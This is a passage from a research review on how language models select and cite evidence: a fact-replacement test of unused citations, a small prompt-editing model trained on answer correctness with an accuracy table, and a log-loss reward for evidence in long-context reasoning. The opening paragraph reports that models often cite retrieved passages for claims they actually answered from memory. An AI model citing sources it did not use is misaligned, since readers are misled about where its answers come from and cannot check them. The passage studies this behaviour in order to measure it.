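In text retrieval, models can also cite passages they did not use. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a fact in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original fact, it must have answered from memory. Across six models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of classifiable claims. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still cited a passage, about the same share as for claims from the passages. Deleting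 passages one at a time and measuring the effect on the answer separated the two kinds of claim only weakly, with an AUC between 0.54 and 0.67.

The replacement method would suit tables. A researcher could flip the labels of the rows that TabSieve names and check whether its prediction changes accordingly, then flip the same number of labels among the unnamed rows for comparison. The context would stay the same size, and if the flipped rows in both groups had the same mix of labels, both flips would change the class proportions equally.

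### Selection that changes the context

A system can guarantee that a prediction doesn't depend on rejected rows by deleting them before the model answers. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for language model prompts in *You Only Edit Once*. A small editor model (1.7 billion parameters) reads the query, the retrieved demonstrations and some alternatives, then keeps the set, deletes one demonstration or replaces one. A second model answers from the resulting prompt. In training, the editor's reward was 1 if that answer was correct and 0 otherwise, so the reward didn't depend on similarity.

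With one demonstration per prompt, editing raised the average accuracy of four models on three text classification tasks from 81.2% to 88.1%. With four demonstrations, the average gain was about three points. The study also has the random control that the TabSieve trials lack. These are the accuracies of Llama 3 8B on a question-classification dataset, with one demonstration:

| Who edits the prompt | Accuracy |
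|---|---|
| Nobody | 52.8% |
| A random choice among the edits | 23.2% |
| The small model before training | 31.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, by instruction | 57.8% |
| The small model after training | 65.6% |

Every prompt in this comparison had one demonstration, so the differences in accuracy come from which demonstration was used. Letting the untrained editor choose it lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. With four demonstrations on the same dataset, the trained editor raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy by 8.2 points. Using the true answers to pick the best edit for each query would have raised it by 26 points, so the trained editor still had room to improve.

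The editor was trained with Llama 3 8B as the answering model, but it also helped other models without retraining. It added about 11% to the running time in one test. It helped less consistently in longer prompts, improving results in 18 of 24 set-ups with 8 or 16 demonstrations. On mathematics problems, accuracy changed by less than one point on one dataset and fell by 0.8 and 1.9 points on another.

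A reward can also measure how much the evidence helps instead of only whether the answer is right. In *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), a model answers questions about long texts by adding passages to a list of evidence, dropping them or linking them. A second, fixed model computes the average log loss per token of the correct answer, first without the evidence (ℓ₀) and then with it (ℓ₁). Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the value of the evidence is

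V = (ℓ₀ − ℓ₁) / ℓ₀

The value is 0.75 if the evidence lowers the loss from 2.0 to 0.5, and −0.25 if misleading evidence raises it from 2.0 to 2.5. In a table, a mislabelled row that resembled the query would tend to lower this value, whereas TabSieve's evidence reward would count the row as a correct choice. Both this method and the prompt editor work on text, so neither has been shown to keep mislabelled rows out of a table's context.
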